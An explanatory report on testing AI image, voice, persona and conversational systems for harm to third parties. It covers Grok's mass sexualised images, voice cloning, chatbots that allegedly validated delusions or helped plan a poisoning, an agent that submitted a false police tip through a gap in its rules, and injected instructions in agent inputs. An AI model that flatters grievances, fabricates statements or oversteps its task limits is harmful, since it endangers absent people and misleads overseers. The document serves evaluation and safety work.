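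On December 31, Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. According to Indicator, the detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on December 31.

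The table shows what happened next. It mostly follows AI Forensics' timeline, with additions from Conger and colleagues and from Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026).

| January 2026 | Outside warnings | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | French authorities open an investigation | Musk warns that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as those who upload it |
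| 5–7 | AI Forensics publishes the first large count | X's head of product reports record engagement, without mentioning the images |
| 8–9 | The Internet Watch Foundation reports criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13, allegedly made with Grok | X restricts image-making to paying users |
| 12–15 | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok; British and Californian authorities open investigations | X announces that Grok's account will no longer show real people in revealing clothing |

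Restricting the editor to paying users reduced the number of people who could abuse it, but it would still make the same images for those who paid. AI Forensics found that verified accounts had made 22% of the images before the restriction and nearly all of them afterwards. If those accounts had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%, but their victims would have been no safer.

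New filters probably reduced sexualized images more than the paywall did. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to under 10% by January 13–14. A paywall alone would not obviously cause such a fall, since paying users can want the same pictures as others.

After the restrictions took effect, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could make sexual content in private. IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that, by the middle of the year, researchers believed the new filters had reduced the undressing of real people, though sexual deepfakes of famous women remained.

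X opened the editor to everyone, then limited access, and then added the most important filters. The cautious order would have been to add those filters first, then offer limited access, and then open the editor to everyone.

### How many images, and how certain the counts are

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, and 101 of those (0.5% of the sample) appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

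The second figure, the estimate for children, is based on only 101 images, so chance affects it much more. Each sampled image represents about 231 images. A count of 101 has a standard error of about 10, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 20 images either way, or about 4,500 after scaling up. The estimate therefore ranges from about 18,800 to 27,900. For all sexualised images, the margin is only about 31,000 either side of 3 million.

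These ranges don't account for classification errors. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH had a language model label the images, then checked by hand every image labeled as showing a child. This check would remove adults mistaken for children, but it wouldn't find children the model had missed. If the model caught 80% of the images of children, the true figure would be about 29,000. CCDH counted only people who were clearly under 18, which also makes an underestimate more likely.

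The larger figure depends heavily on what counts as "sexualised". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH didn't examine the prompts or original pictures, so it couldn't tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether Grok had invented the person. The estimate of three million sexualised images is therefore not a count of victims.

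Two other counts used different definitions and dates.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud, for AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | December 29 – January 8 | January 1–7 | December 25 – January 1 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal clothing |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |

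In the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found that 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Most of these young people were not in minimal clothing, so this figure is not comparable to CCDH's 0.5%, although people sometimes compare the two. Bouchaud checked this group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's share is more than three times as high, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. CCDH used a broader definition and most of its sample came from after Musk's post, while Bouchaud doesn't present the AI Forensics collection as representative.

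In Bouchaud's data, only 6% of the images showed a public figure the software could recognise, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Of the replies that tagged Grok, 97.5% came under somebody else's post. This shows how the design brought strangers to other people's photographs, but it doesn't measure nonconsensual editing, because the figure includes people who were only asking the chatbot a question. In several cases, a teenager had asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself, for example as a ballerina, and other users then asked for sexual or degrading versions.

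The case also bears on whether a new tool adds victims or merely replaces older tools. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't directly comparable, but most people who used Grok this way in January seem unlikely to have gone to such a forum otherwise.

### Misuse by users, or a choice by the developer

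The company blames the users, describing them as "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). It also said it had promptly tightened its protections and that its software now screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards.

In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the suit as one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children between December 8 and February 18 and used Grok to sexualise them.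 Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports that the company calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Quartz (2026) reports that xAI claims to have removed 52,222 accounts so far that year and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, contributing to at least 244 arrests.

Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok images on November 23, 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product", according to *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images* (So, 2026). It also alleges that Grok's written instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Oregon alleges that the companies did too little adversarial testing before release, filtered prompts and images inadequately,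 and lacked adequate independent evaluation. The courts have not ruled on these allegations.

Both states rely on consumer protection law, so their cases depend largely on what the companies told the public about safety. Oregon also argues that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). That claim is closer to the question a lab faces before a release, which is whether its safeguards are adequate.

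People shown in the images have brought their own suits:

- A South Carolina woman alleges that she posted a fully clothed photograph on January 2 and found a Grok-altered version on X the next day, according to KQED. She wants to represent everyone in the country whom Grok sexualised without consent. Her claims include defective design and negligence, according to Watwe (2026), in *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.
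- Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, alleges that users had Grok undress her in photographs, including some from when she was 14. CNN reports that xAI sued her in turn, arguing that by agreeing to xAI's terms of service she had accepted that any dispute must be brought in Texas.
- A Wyoming woman in her twenties alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from one photograph of her at about age 11, according to Michigan Public (2026).

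xAI's argument against St. Clair would weaken the position of any non-user who had ever agreed to the company's terms. She was not operating Grok when strangers had it alter her photographs, yet the company argues that those terms also govern that harm.

The people who made these requests are responsible for them, as the company says, and some committed serious crimes. Their responsibility doesn't settle whether the release was reasonable. AI Forensics found that users needed only simple, direct requests in the first week, so for most of these images there was no safeguard to get around. The drop in mid-January also suggests that the company could have prevented many of them by launching with the filters it added within about two weeks.

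The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, notes in *Grok'd* that the rival products ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana had basic safeguards and were far less visibly abused. This comparison adds some evidence, but abuse of those products may also be harder to see because they don't post their pictures on a social network by default.

### Testing an editor on people who agreed to it

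The photo-editing team can test for this harm with photographs of adults who have consented. The volunteers need to know that a failed test may produce a sexual picture of them. The team should agree with each volunteer on who may see the results and when the team will delete them, and should let volunteers withdraw at any time. Software can grade and blur most of the pictures so that few people see them.

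The requests should cover several kinds of harm, including sexualised clothing or poses, humiliation, false scenes such as an arrest, and the removal of religious dress. Testers should grade the picture as well as whether the system refused, because a test that only checked for bikinis would have recorded the leotards as a success.

Suppose 300 volunteers each provide photographs for 20 harmful requests, and the editor refuses all 6,000. If the correlation between results for the same person is 0.05, these tests provide as much information as about 3,100 independent ones. By the same rule as for false statements, the lab can then be 95% confident that the editor fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests. To convert this rate into a number of victims, the lab also needs to know how many harmful requests to expect.

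For example, if one in 1,000 of the four million pictures of other people comes with a request to sexualise them, the editor will receive 4,000 such requests a month. If it complies with 1% of them, it will produce 40 sexualised pictures a month.

The team should report results by sex and apparent age, because an average can hide large differences. Suppose the editor fails on 0.1% of requests about men and 1.9% of requests about women. A test with equal numbers of each would show a 1% failure rate. But if 90% of real requests concern women, the editor will produce about 69 pictures a month, not the 40 that a 1% rate implies. The 90% is hypothetical, but in Bouchaud's sample 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women.

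Apparent age is harder to test. In most countries, producing or possessing sexual images of children is a crime even to test a safeguard, so a lab must not try to produce them. The British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers in November 2025, but a lab needs legal advice in every country where it tests. With parents' permission, it can check whether the system recognises children in ordinary photographs during harmless edits.

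The safest rule is for the editor to refuse to sexualise anyone in an uploaded photograph, whatever age they appear to be. Mistaking a 15-year-old for a 19-year-old then does much less damage. Age still matters for people the model invents. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), by the child-protection organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human, recommends keeping pictures of children apart from adult sexual content in training data, because a model trained on both can combine them.

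### Distribution, stages and a number for withdrawal

The lab should test the editor together with any sharing feature, because refusal tests don't measure how far a harmful picture will spread. Grok's account posted its pictures under the original photograph, where the person's friends and followers could see them. Testers can make a harmless picture, note who can see it by default, report it, and time how long every copy takes to disappear. CCDH found that 29 of the 101 images of children were still public on January 15, and Engadget reported that some images could still be opened at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

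Making results private by default would avoid much of this. The person in the photograph should also have some control. Thirty-five attorneys general asked xAI to let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. That would help X users, but not someone without an account whose former partner uploads a private picture.

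A staged launch can limit the damage from harms the tests missed. The lab could begin with staff and volunteers editing their own pictures, then open the editor to perhaps 1% of accounts with public sharing turned off, and only later to everyone. At each stage it would compare the number of harmful requests with its forecast. Demand can change suddenly, as it did after Musk's post. If harmful requests to the photo editor also rose fourteenfold, the number of pictures would rise from 40 a month to 560, even with no change in the model.

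Before launch, the lab should also decide how many sexualised pictures it must find before it withdraws the feature. The forecast of 40 a month is one per 100,000 pictures of other people. If the lab checked a random sample of 20,000 pictures of other people each day, it would expect to find a sexualised one about every five days. If it withdrew the feature whenever it found three in a day, it would do so by chance a little less often than once every two years at the forecast rate. If the true rate rose tenfold, the lab would reach the limit within a week more than 90% of the time. A sample of the same size from Grok in late December contained more than 10,000 people in minimal clothing.

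The reviewers can't tell from a picture whether the person consented, so this number should count every sexualised picture of someone in an uploaded photograph. One confirmed sexual image of a child should be enough for the lab to suspend editing of people until it has found and fixed the flaw that allowed the image. A malicious user could provoke a suspension, but losing the editor for a few days harms users less than such a picture harms a child.

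Outsiders should be able to check the lab's numbers. AI Forensics produced its count within days from public posts, but it couldn't have done so for a private app. Access to public data is not certain either. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on sexual images made without consent.

### Cloned voices

A voice model can copy a person's voice from a short recording. In January 2024, a recording in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist remarks spread online. The principal received threats. Police later concluded that the school's athletic director had made the recording with AI.

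Listeners can't be relied on to notice that a voice is cloned. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI described a model that could imitate a speaker from 15 seconds of audio. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent, and suggested a list of prominent people whose voices such tools should not copy. But when *Consumer Reports* examined six voice-cloning products in 2025, it found that four had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had agreed.

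A conversational system can also imitate someone without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases in testing where the voice assistant began speaking in a voice like the user's. OpenAI added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice and stops the conversation if they differ. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English conversations were false.

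To test a voice feature, a lab can recruit consenting speakers, ask the system to imitate them, and measure the resemblance. Speaker-recognition software can compare thousands of recordings with little effort. The speakers' relatives and colleagues can judge whether they would have believed a call in the imitated voice, which is closer to the actual harm. The speakers should include people with regional accents and people who speak less common languages, since both the imitation and the safeguards may work differently for them. The lab should also test requests that describe a voice without naming its owner. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew a voice called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like hers, although OpenAI said it had hired another actress and had not intended a resemblance.

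A list of protected voices helps politicians and actors, but not private people such as a school principal. To protect private people, the system should ask the speaker to read a new random sentence aloud before it copies their voice, because an old recording won't contain that sentence. People who are losing their speech can still pass this check, so the system can restore their familiar voice, which is one of the best uses of the technology. People who have already lost their speech need another way to prove that an old recording is theirs.

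### Personas of real people

In *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025), Reuters reported finding dozens of such chatbots on Meta's platforms. Users had built many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had built at least three. In weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real celebrities and made sexual advances. One imitated a 16-year-old actor and, when a tester asked for a picture of him at the beach, produced a realistic shirtless image. Meta said its tools should not have produced such pictures and blamed poor enforcement of its rules.

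Private people are harder to protect. Jennifer Ann Crecente was 18 when a former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In October 2024, her father discovered a chatbot with her name and yearbook photograph on Character.AI, a service where users create personas for others to talk to. He found it only because he had set up an automatic alert for her name years after her death. Character.AI removed the chatbot after the family complained, *The Washington Post* reported that month. A filter based on a list of celebrities would not have caught it.

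A lab can test persona tools by building private personas of consenting people, some famous and some unknown. It would record how many the system blocks, how many carry a clear label, and whether the chatbot claims to be the real person when a user sincerely asks. It should also check whether the chatbot invents opinions or private facts about the person, or produces sexual content. For people who have died, close relatives can give permission, though they may disagree with one another.

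Names alone are a poor basis for blocking personas, as they are for blocking answers. A full name together with a photograph is a much stronger sign that a persona copies a real person. When a creator uploads both, the service could keep the persona private until the creator shows that the person has agreed. Historical figures and public officials need a different rule, because this one would prevent pupils from questioning a persona of Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson.

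### What broad blocking would cost

The easiest way to pass all these tests is to refuse every request involving a real person, but users would then lose political cartoons, portraits, restored family photographs, impressions of famous voices and ordinary edits of their own pictures. X's January rule against revealing clothing would stop a woman from seeing herself in a new swimsuit, or a clothing company from showing one on a model who agreed to it. IBTimes UK reports that users on Reddit and deepfake forums have complained about Grok's tighter moderation, but this is weak evidence of lost value because some of them were presumably complaining about images the filters should block.

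The team should therefore include a set of legitimate requests in the test and count every refusal as an error, as with questions about people. It should test political satire in a separate set. A picture of a minister in a clown costume may be unfair, but ridicule of the powerful is a normal part of politics, and a label can make clear that the picture is not genuine. A realistic picture of the same minister taking a bribe is different, because viewers may believe it if somebody removes the label.

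Sexual satire and nude art are harder cases. Some political caricature has always been obscene, and an image editor that won't sexualise a photographed person will block it along with the abuse. The loss seems acceptable for a general-purpose assistant, because someone shown in a fake sexual image can't make the people who saw it forget it, while an artist can still draw the picture, use another program, or ask for a nude figure that resembles nobody real.

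Consensual edits are easier to keep allowing. Before showing someone in swimwear or underwear, the image editor could require the person in the photograph to confirm with a live picture of their face. This would require the lab to process biometric data, so it should do the comparison on the user's device where possible and delete the result. The same check would distinguish a woman who wants to see her own photograph without a headscarf from a stranger who wants to remove it. A filter that checks only the finished picture could not tell these requests apart. AI Forensics argues that rules limited to "sexually explicit" images miss the harm of a stranger removing the headscarf.

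## Testing for harm to people who are targeted

A conversational system can contribute to harming someone without describing them falsely or imitating them. It can give a user practical help, such as the lethal dose of a plant. It can confirm a user's false belief, for example that his mother is spying on him. And when it works as an agent, it can itself harm an outsider, even if nobody intended that.

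Practical help, false beliefs and actions by agents need separate tests. To test for practical help, testers can ask the system for the lethal dose of a substance and see whether it refuses. Users can develop false beliefs over weeks of conversation in which no single message breaks a rule, so testers have to hold long conversations. To test agents, they have to supply tools and simulated strangers, then check what happened to the strangers.

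### Why only one side reaches the model

A user who complains to an assistant about her husband chooses what it learns about him. The way developers build assistants reinforces this. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* reports that standard chat templates, which format a conversation for the model, typically put all human input under a single "user" role, and that training then optimises the response for that user. The husband's words appear only if she quotes them, and the assistant can't ask to meet him as a couples counsellor could. If the assistant has a memory, her version may also carry over into later conversations.

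Training on users' approval makes the imbalance worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model, which flatters and agrees, became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than a non-sycophantic one did, and it prompted users to consider that person's view far less often. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers as better, so training on such ratings will make a model more sycophantic.

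### The cases so far

James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI on November 5, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that he fell violently ill and months later found a handwritten list of substances and doses, some marked "lethal", with a reminder at the top to clear all conversations and log out of ChatGPT. The suit alleges that the chatbot encouraged his wife's suspicion that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing.

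She allegedly presented her questions about oleander, a poisonous plant, as self-protection, saying her husband might feed it to her. Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much could be fatal and how someone might hide it. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect it, ChatGPT allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". The suit also alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" for the murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

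These are allegations. Prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to law enforcement. In other pending cases, AI companies have argued that chatbot output is protected speech and denied direct responsibility for crimes their users commit.

In Connecticut in August 2025, a man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT assured the son he was not delusional, and supported his beliefs that her printer was a surveillance device and that she had tried to poison him through his car's air vents. According to the complaint, Adams never used ChatGPT and didn't know what it was telling her son about her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT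 responds to signs of distress.

Stalkers have used chatbots for encouragement and to harass their victims. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged a podcaster with stalking more than ten women. According to the indictment, he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend, and wrote that it encouraged him to continue his podcast because it was attracting "haters". In early 2025, a Massachusetts man agreed to plead guilty to stalking a professor. He had given chatbots her home address and had them impersonate her in chats with strangers, whom they invited to her house.

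In February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed several people, including students and relatives. The attacker reportedly used ChatGPT for tactical advice (Kitson, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, 2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and later said that the attacker had opened a second one. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The province has also sued the company for not notifying the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

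Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts the Gates case as the tenth homicide in under two years that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting, although Gates survived. A lab can take test scenarios from these cases but can't estimate a rate from them. Lawyers choose the worst passages for a complaint, and nobody has a comparable count of users whom a chatbot talked out of an attack.

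### Long conversations about an absent person

A lab can test for harm to people who are targeted by having a second model play the user. The simulated user starts with an ordinary grievance and moves, over 50 or 100 messages, to suspicion, surveillance and revenge. Short tests would miss much of the problem. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its models' safety performance can degrade in longer interactions, according to Gizmodo. Even without degradation, an assistant with a 0.5% chance of a serious failure at each message will fail at least once in 39% of 100-message conversations.

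Suppose the simulated user says that her husband changed his phone password, and she decides that he is plotting against her. Graders would score three things.

| What graders score | A good response | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant endorses the account | Points out that a new password has many possible explanations | Agrees that he is plotting |
| Whether it raises the absent person's interests | Mentions that he may have a reason she doesn't know about | Describes him only as a threat |
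| Whether it assists against him | Explains how to secure her own accounts | Explains how to read his messages secretly |

Whether an assistant mentions the other person's perspective and whether it helps harm that person should be scored separately, because an assistant could add "he may see it differently" to every reply and still help a user break into his phone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a model labeled whether each output mentioned the other person's perspective, and expert annotators validated the labels. A lab could grade thousands of conversations this way.

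Graders usually can't know whether the user's account is true. One way around this is to write every dispute twice, once from each side. In one conversation, a woman says her business partner is stealing from the firm. In the other, the partner says she invented the theft to force him out. The two accounts contradict each other, so an assistant that endorses both has made at least one error, and the graders don't need to know which. If it endorses 70% of accounts regardless of who is telling the story, it will endorse both sides in about 98 of 200 disputes.

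Two studies have designs that a lab could adapt. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) uses 24 prompts about ambiguous situations in early romances, schools, workplaces and friendships, half told by someone involved and half by a detached narrator. If the assistant judges the absent person more harshly when the narrator is involved, it is probably deferring to the user. *BayesBench* (2026) has a simulated user describe a social conflict over several turns, and inserts a multiple-choice question that is then removed from the conversation. A lab could ask such a question after every message, about how likely it is that the husband is plotting. If the estimate rises when the user only repeats the accusation, the assistant is treating repetition as evidence.

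The test also needs simulated users whose accusations are true. An assistant that always defended the absent person would fail a user whose partner is violent, and advice to talk things over with the partner could put the user in danger. Some of the simulated users should have strong evidence, such as a written threat, and graders should count unwarranted doubt as an error.

Often the best response is the same whatever the user intends. Someone who sincerely fears that her husband will poison her needs to know the symptoms, how to reach a poison centre and where she could stay, but not whether an autopsy would detect the poison. A lab can build many of its test cases this way, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess the user's motives.

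### Adjusting how far a model relies on its user

*TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer can change how readily a model relies on claims that it can't verify. It used 2,000 generated conversations, each with two replies that complete the user's request, only one of which relies on the user's claim. A model can distrust a claim in this sense without refusing the request. For example, if a tenant says that her landlord has been entering the flat, a reply can explain her rights and help her keep a record without declaring the landlord guilty.

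The researchers used 1,800 of the conversations to learn a set of adjustments to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and kept 200 for testing. Adding the adjustments made six open-weight models from three families more trusting, and subtracting them made the models less so. The researchers then tried the same adjustments in tests of agents.

| Test | Model | Normal | With trust strongly reduced |
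|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score when users request harmful tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | 25.5% | 11.2% |
| Success of malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads | Qwen3.5 27B | 33.6% | 7.1% |

With half the reduction in trust, most models lost little performance on harmless tasks, while the full reduction made some overly cautious. The protection against hidden instructions came from lowering trust in the material the agent read. When Lasnier and colleagues lowered trust only in the user, attacks using hidden instructions succeeded as often as before.

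The study didn't test grievances about an absent person, so it can't show that less trust would have protected someone like Adams. Its finding that raising trust made most of the models more harmful is more useful, as a warning. Users dislike an assistant that doubts them, so product teams will be tempted to make theirs more trusting. A team that does so should rerun the grievance tests before release.

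### Agents and strangers

An agent can affect outsiders even if its operator means no harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates malicious operators from benign ones. It divides failures under benign operators into those that start in the agent and those caused by its surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions. One of its examples is a badly configured agent that checks prices by sending another company millions of queries an hour. The queries slow the company's service for everyone else, and the company can't identify the account responsible.

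On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the incident that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that an automated test required the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of those pages had a police tip form.

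In its tip, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site contained no description of a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The police said the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. If they had believed it, they might have questioned an innocent person or given the victim's family false hope. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

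A list of prohibited actions will always have gaps like this one. A safer rule would let the agent send something to an outsider only when the task names the recipient and the user has approved the content. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Other labs should also test agents on copies of websites, using invented people, so that the tests don't harm real outsiders.

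Graders then need to check more than whether the agent finished the user's task. They can record whether it changed a stranger's records, disclosed their data, cost them money or told them something false, and whether anyone could undo it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes a task in which two customers of an online shop match the same search and the system returns the wrong one first. Many agents changed the wrong customer's account, and some leaked that customer's data to the user.

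A better search tool prevented both harms when the user was truthful. It asked for the user's street and checked the answer on the server, and agents completed almost as many tasks as when only one customer matched. But the check accepts anyone who knows the street, and a former partner usually does. The study therefore recommends proper authentication. A lab should also include a tester who knows the victim well.

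A lab needs technical limits on what an agent can reach, because knowing that people are real may not make the agent more careful. Anthropic tested this with Claude Mythos 5 by editing the record of a security exercise so that it gave stronger signs of a real setting. The model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely, but it still acted offensively.

Graders should also check whether the stranger could find out what happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identified 30 agent systems and related documents in which effects on third parties were clearly visible. These rarely gave the people affected notice, a reference number for the action, or a way to challenge it.

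### The therapist's duty and the lab's

Some dangerous users will get past any set of tests, so a lab also has to decide before release what it will do when someone seems to be planning an attack. Therapists have faced this question since the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could readily identify. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her about two months later.

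In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect an intended victim when they determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the circumstances, a therapist can meet this duty by warning the victim, telling the police or taking other reasonable steps. Many other states have adopted some version of the duty, though some only permit a warning and Texas has declined to require one.

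OpenAI rejects a comparable duty to warn in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and can ask more questions at the next session, whereas a lab has never met its millions of users, many of whom write about violence for a novel or a history essay.

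The comparison fits better once a trained employee has read the conversations and concluded that a particular person is in danger. The lab then has much the same information as the psychologist had, so it would be hard to justify a weaker duty merely because the conversation began with a machine.

OpenAI has broadened its practice since 2025. That year, it had people review conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, and said the reviewers could report an imminent threat to the police. To protect users' privacy, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025).

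By April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) stated that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers no longer need an explicit target, method and time, because a dangerous user may not mention them. Users can appeal a ban, but the page describes no procedure for warning the intended victim, which nobody did in Tarasoff's case.

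On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such chats. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, as Constantin reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter.

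### 99 true alarms and 100,000 false ones

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning to attack someone. A detector that catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct. If every alarm went to the police, they would struggle to find the 99 real cases among so many innocent people.

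Human review greatly improves these odds. Suppose reviewers refer 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones for closer investigation, and investigators then keep 90% of the dangerous users referred to them and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 99 | 100,000 |
| First human review | 89 | 1,000 |
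| Closer investigation | 80 | 50 |

The lab would refer 130 people, of whom 50 would be harmless, and would miss 20 of the 100 attackers. At 15 minutes per case, the first review alone would take about 25,000 hours, or roughly 13 people working full-time for a year. The table also assumes that errors at each stage are independent. But a realistic thriller plot may fool both the detector and the reviewer, so the number of wrongful referrals would probably be higher.

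A lab will also struggle to show that its detector catches 99% of dangerous users. By the rule of three used for false statements, it would need about 300 genuine cases with no misses, and probably no lab has that many. Invented cases can fill the gap, but they are likely to be more explicit than real ones. False alarms are easier to measure because ordinary conversations are plentiful. The test set should include conversations with crime writers, abuse survivors describing their attackers, and new parents who have unwanted thoughts of hurting their baby. Such thoughts are common and rarely mean the baby is in danger.

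### Matching the response to the evidence

A weak signal can justify a cheap response even when it can't justify an expensive one.

| Response | Possible benefit to the target | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a dangerous detail | The user loses one source of help | A novelist has to look elsewhere |
| End the chat or pause the account | It may interrupt a fixation | Someone in distress loses support |
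| Have an employee read the conversation | A person can judge the context | A stranger reads private messages |
| Refer the user to the police | Police may prevent an attack | Armed officers may visit an innocent person |
| Warn the target | The target can leave or seek protection | A private conversation reaches someone who may be the real abuser |

An alarm with a one in 1,000 chance of being right is enough reason to withhold the lethal dose of a poison. It may also justify a short human review, if the lab has told users that such reviews happen and limits who can read the messages. A referral requires much stronger evidence, and a direct warning also requires evidence about the relationship between the user and the target. The lab will rarely have the target's address, so it should normally ask the police to pass on the warning.

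A ban alone does little to protect the target, since the user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or switch to another product. It also stops the lab from seeing what the user is planning. A lab that bans someone for planning violence should therefore decide at the same time whether to refer them, and record the reason if it decides not to.

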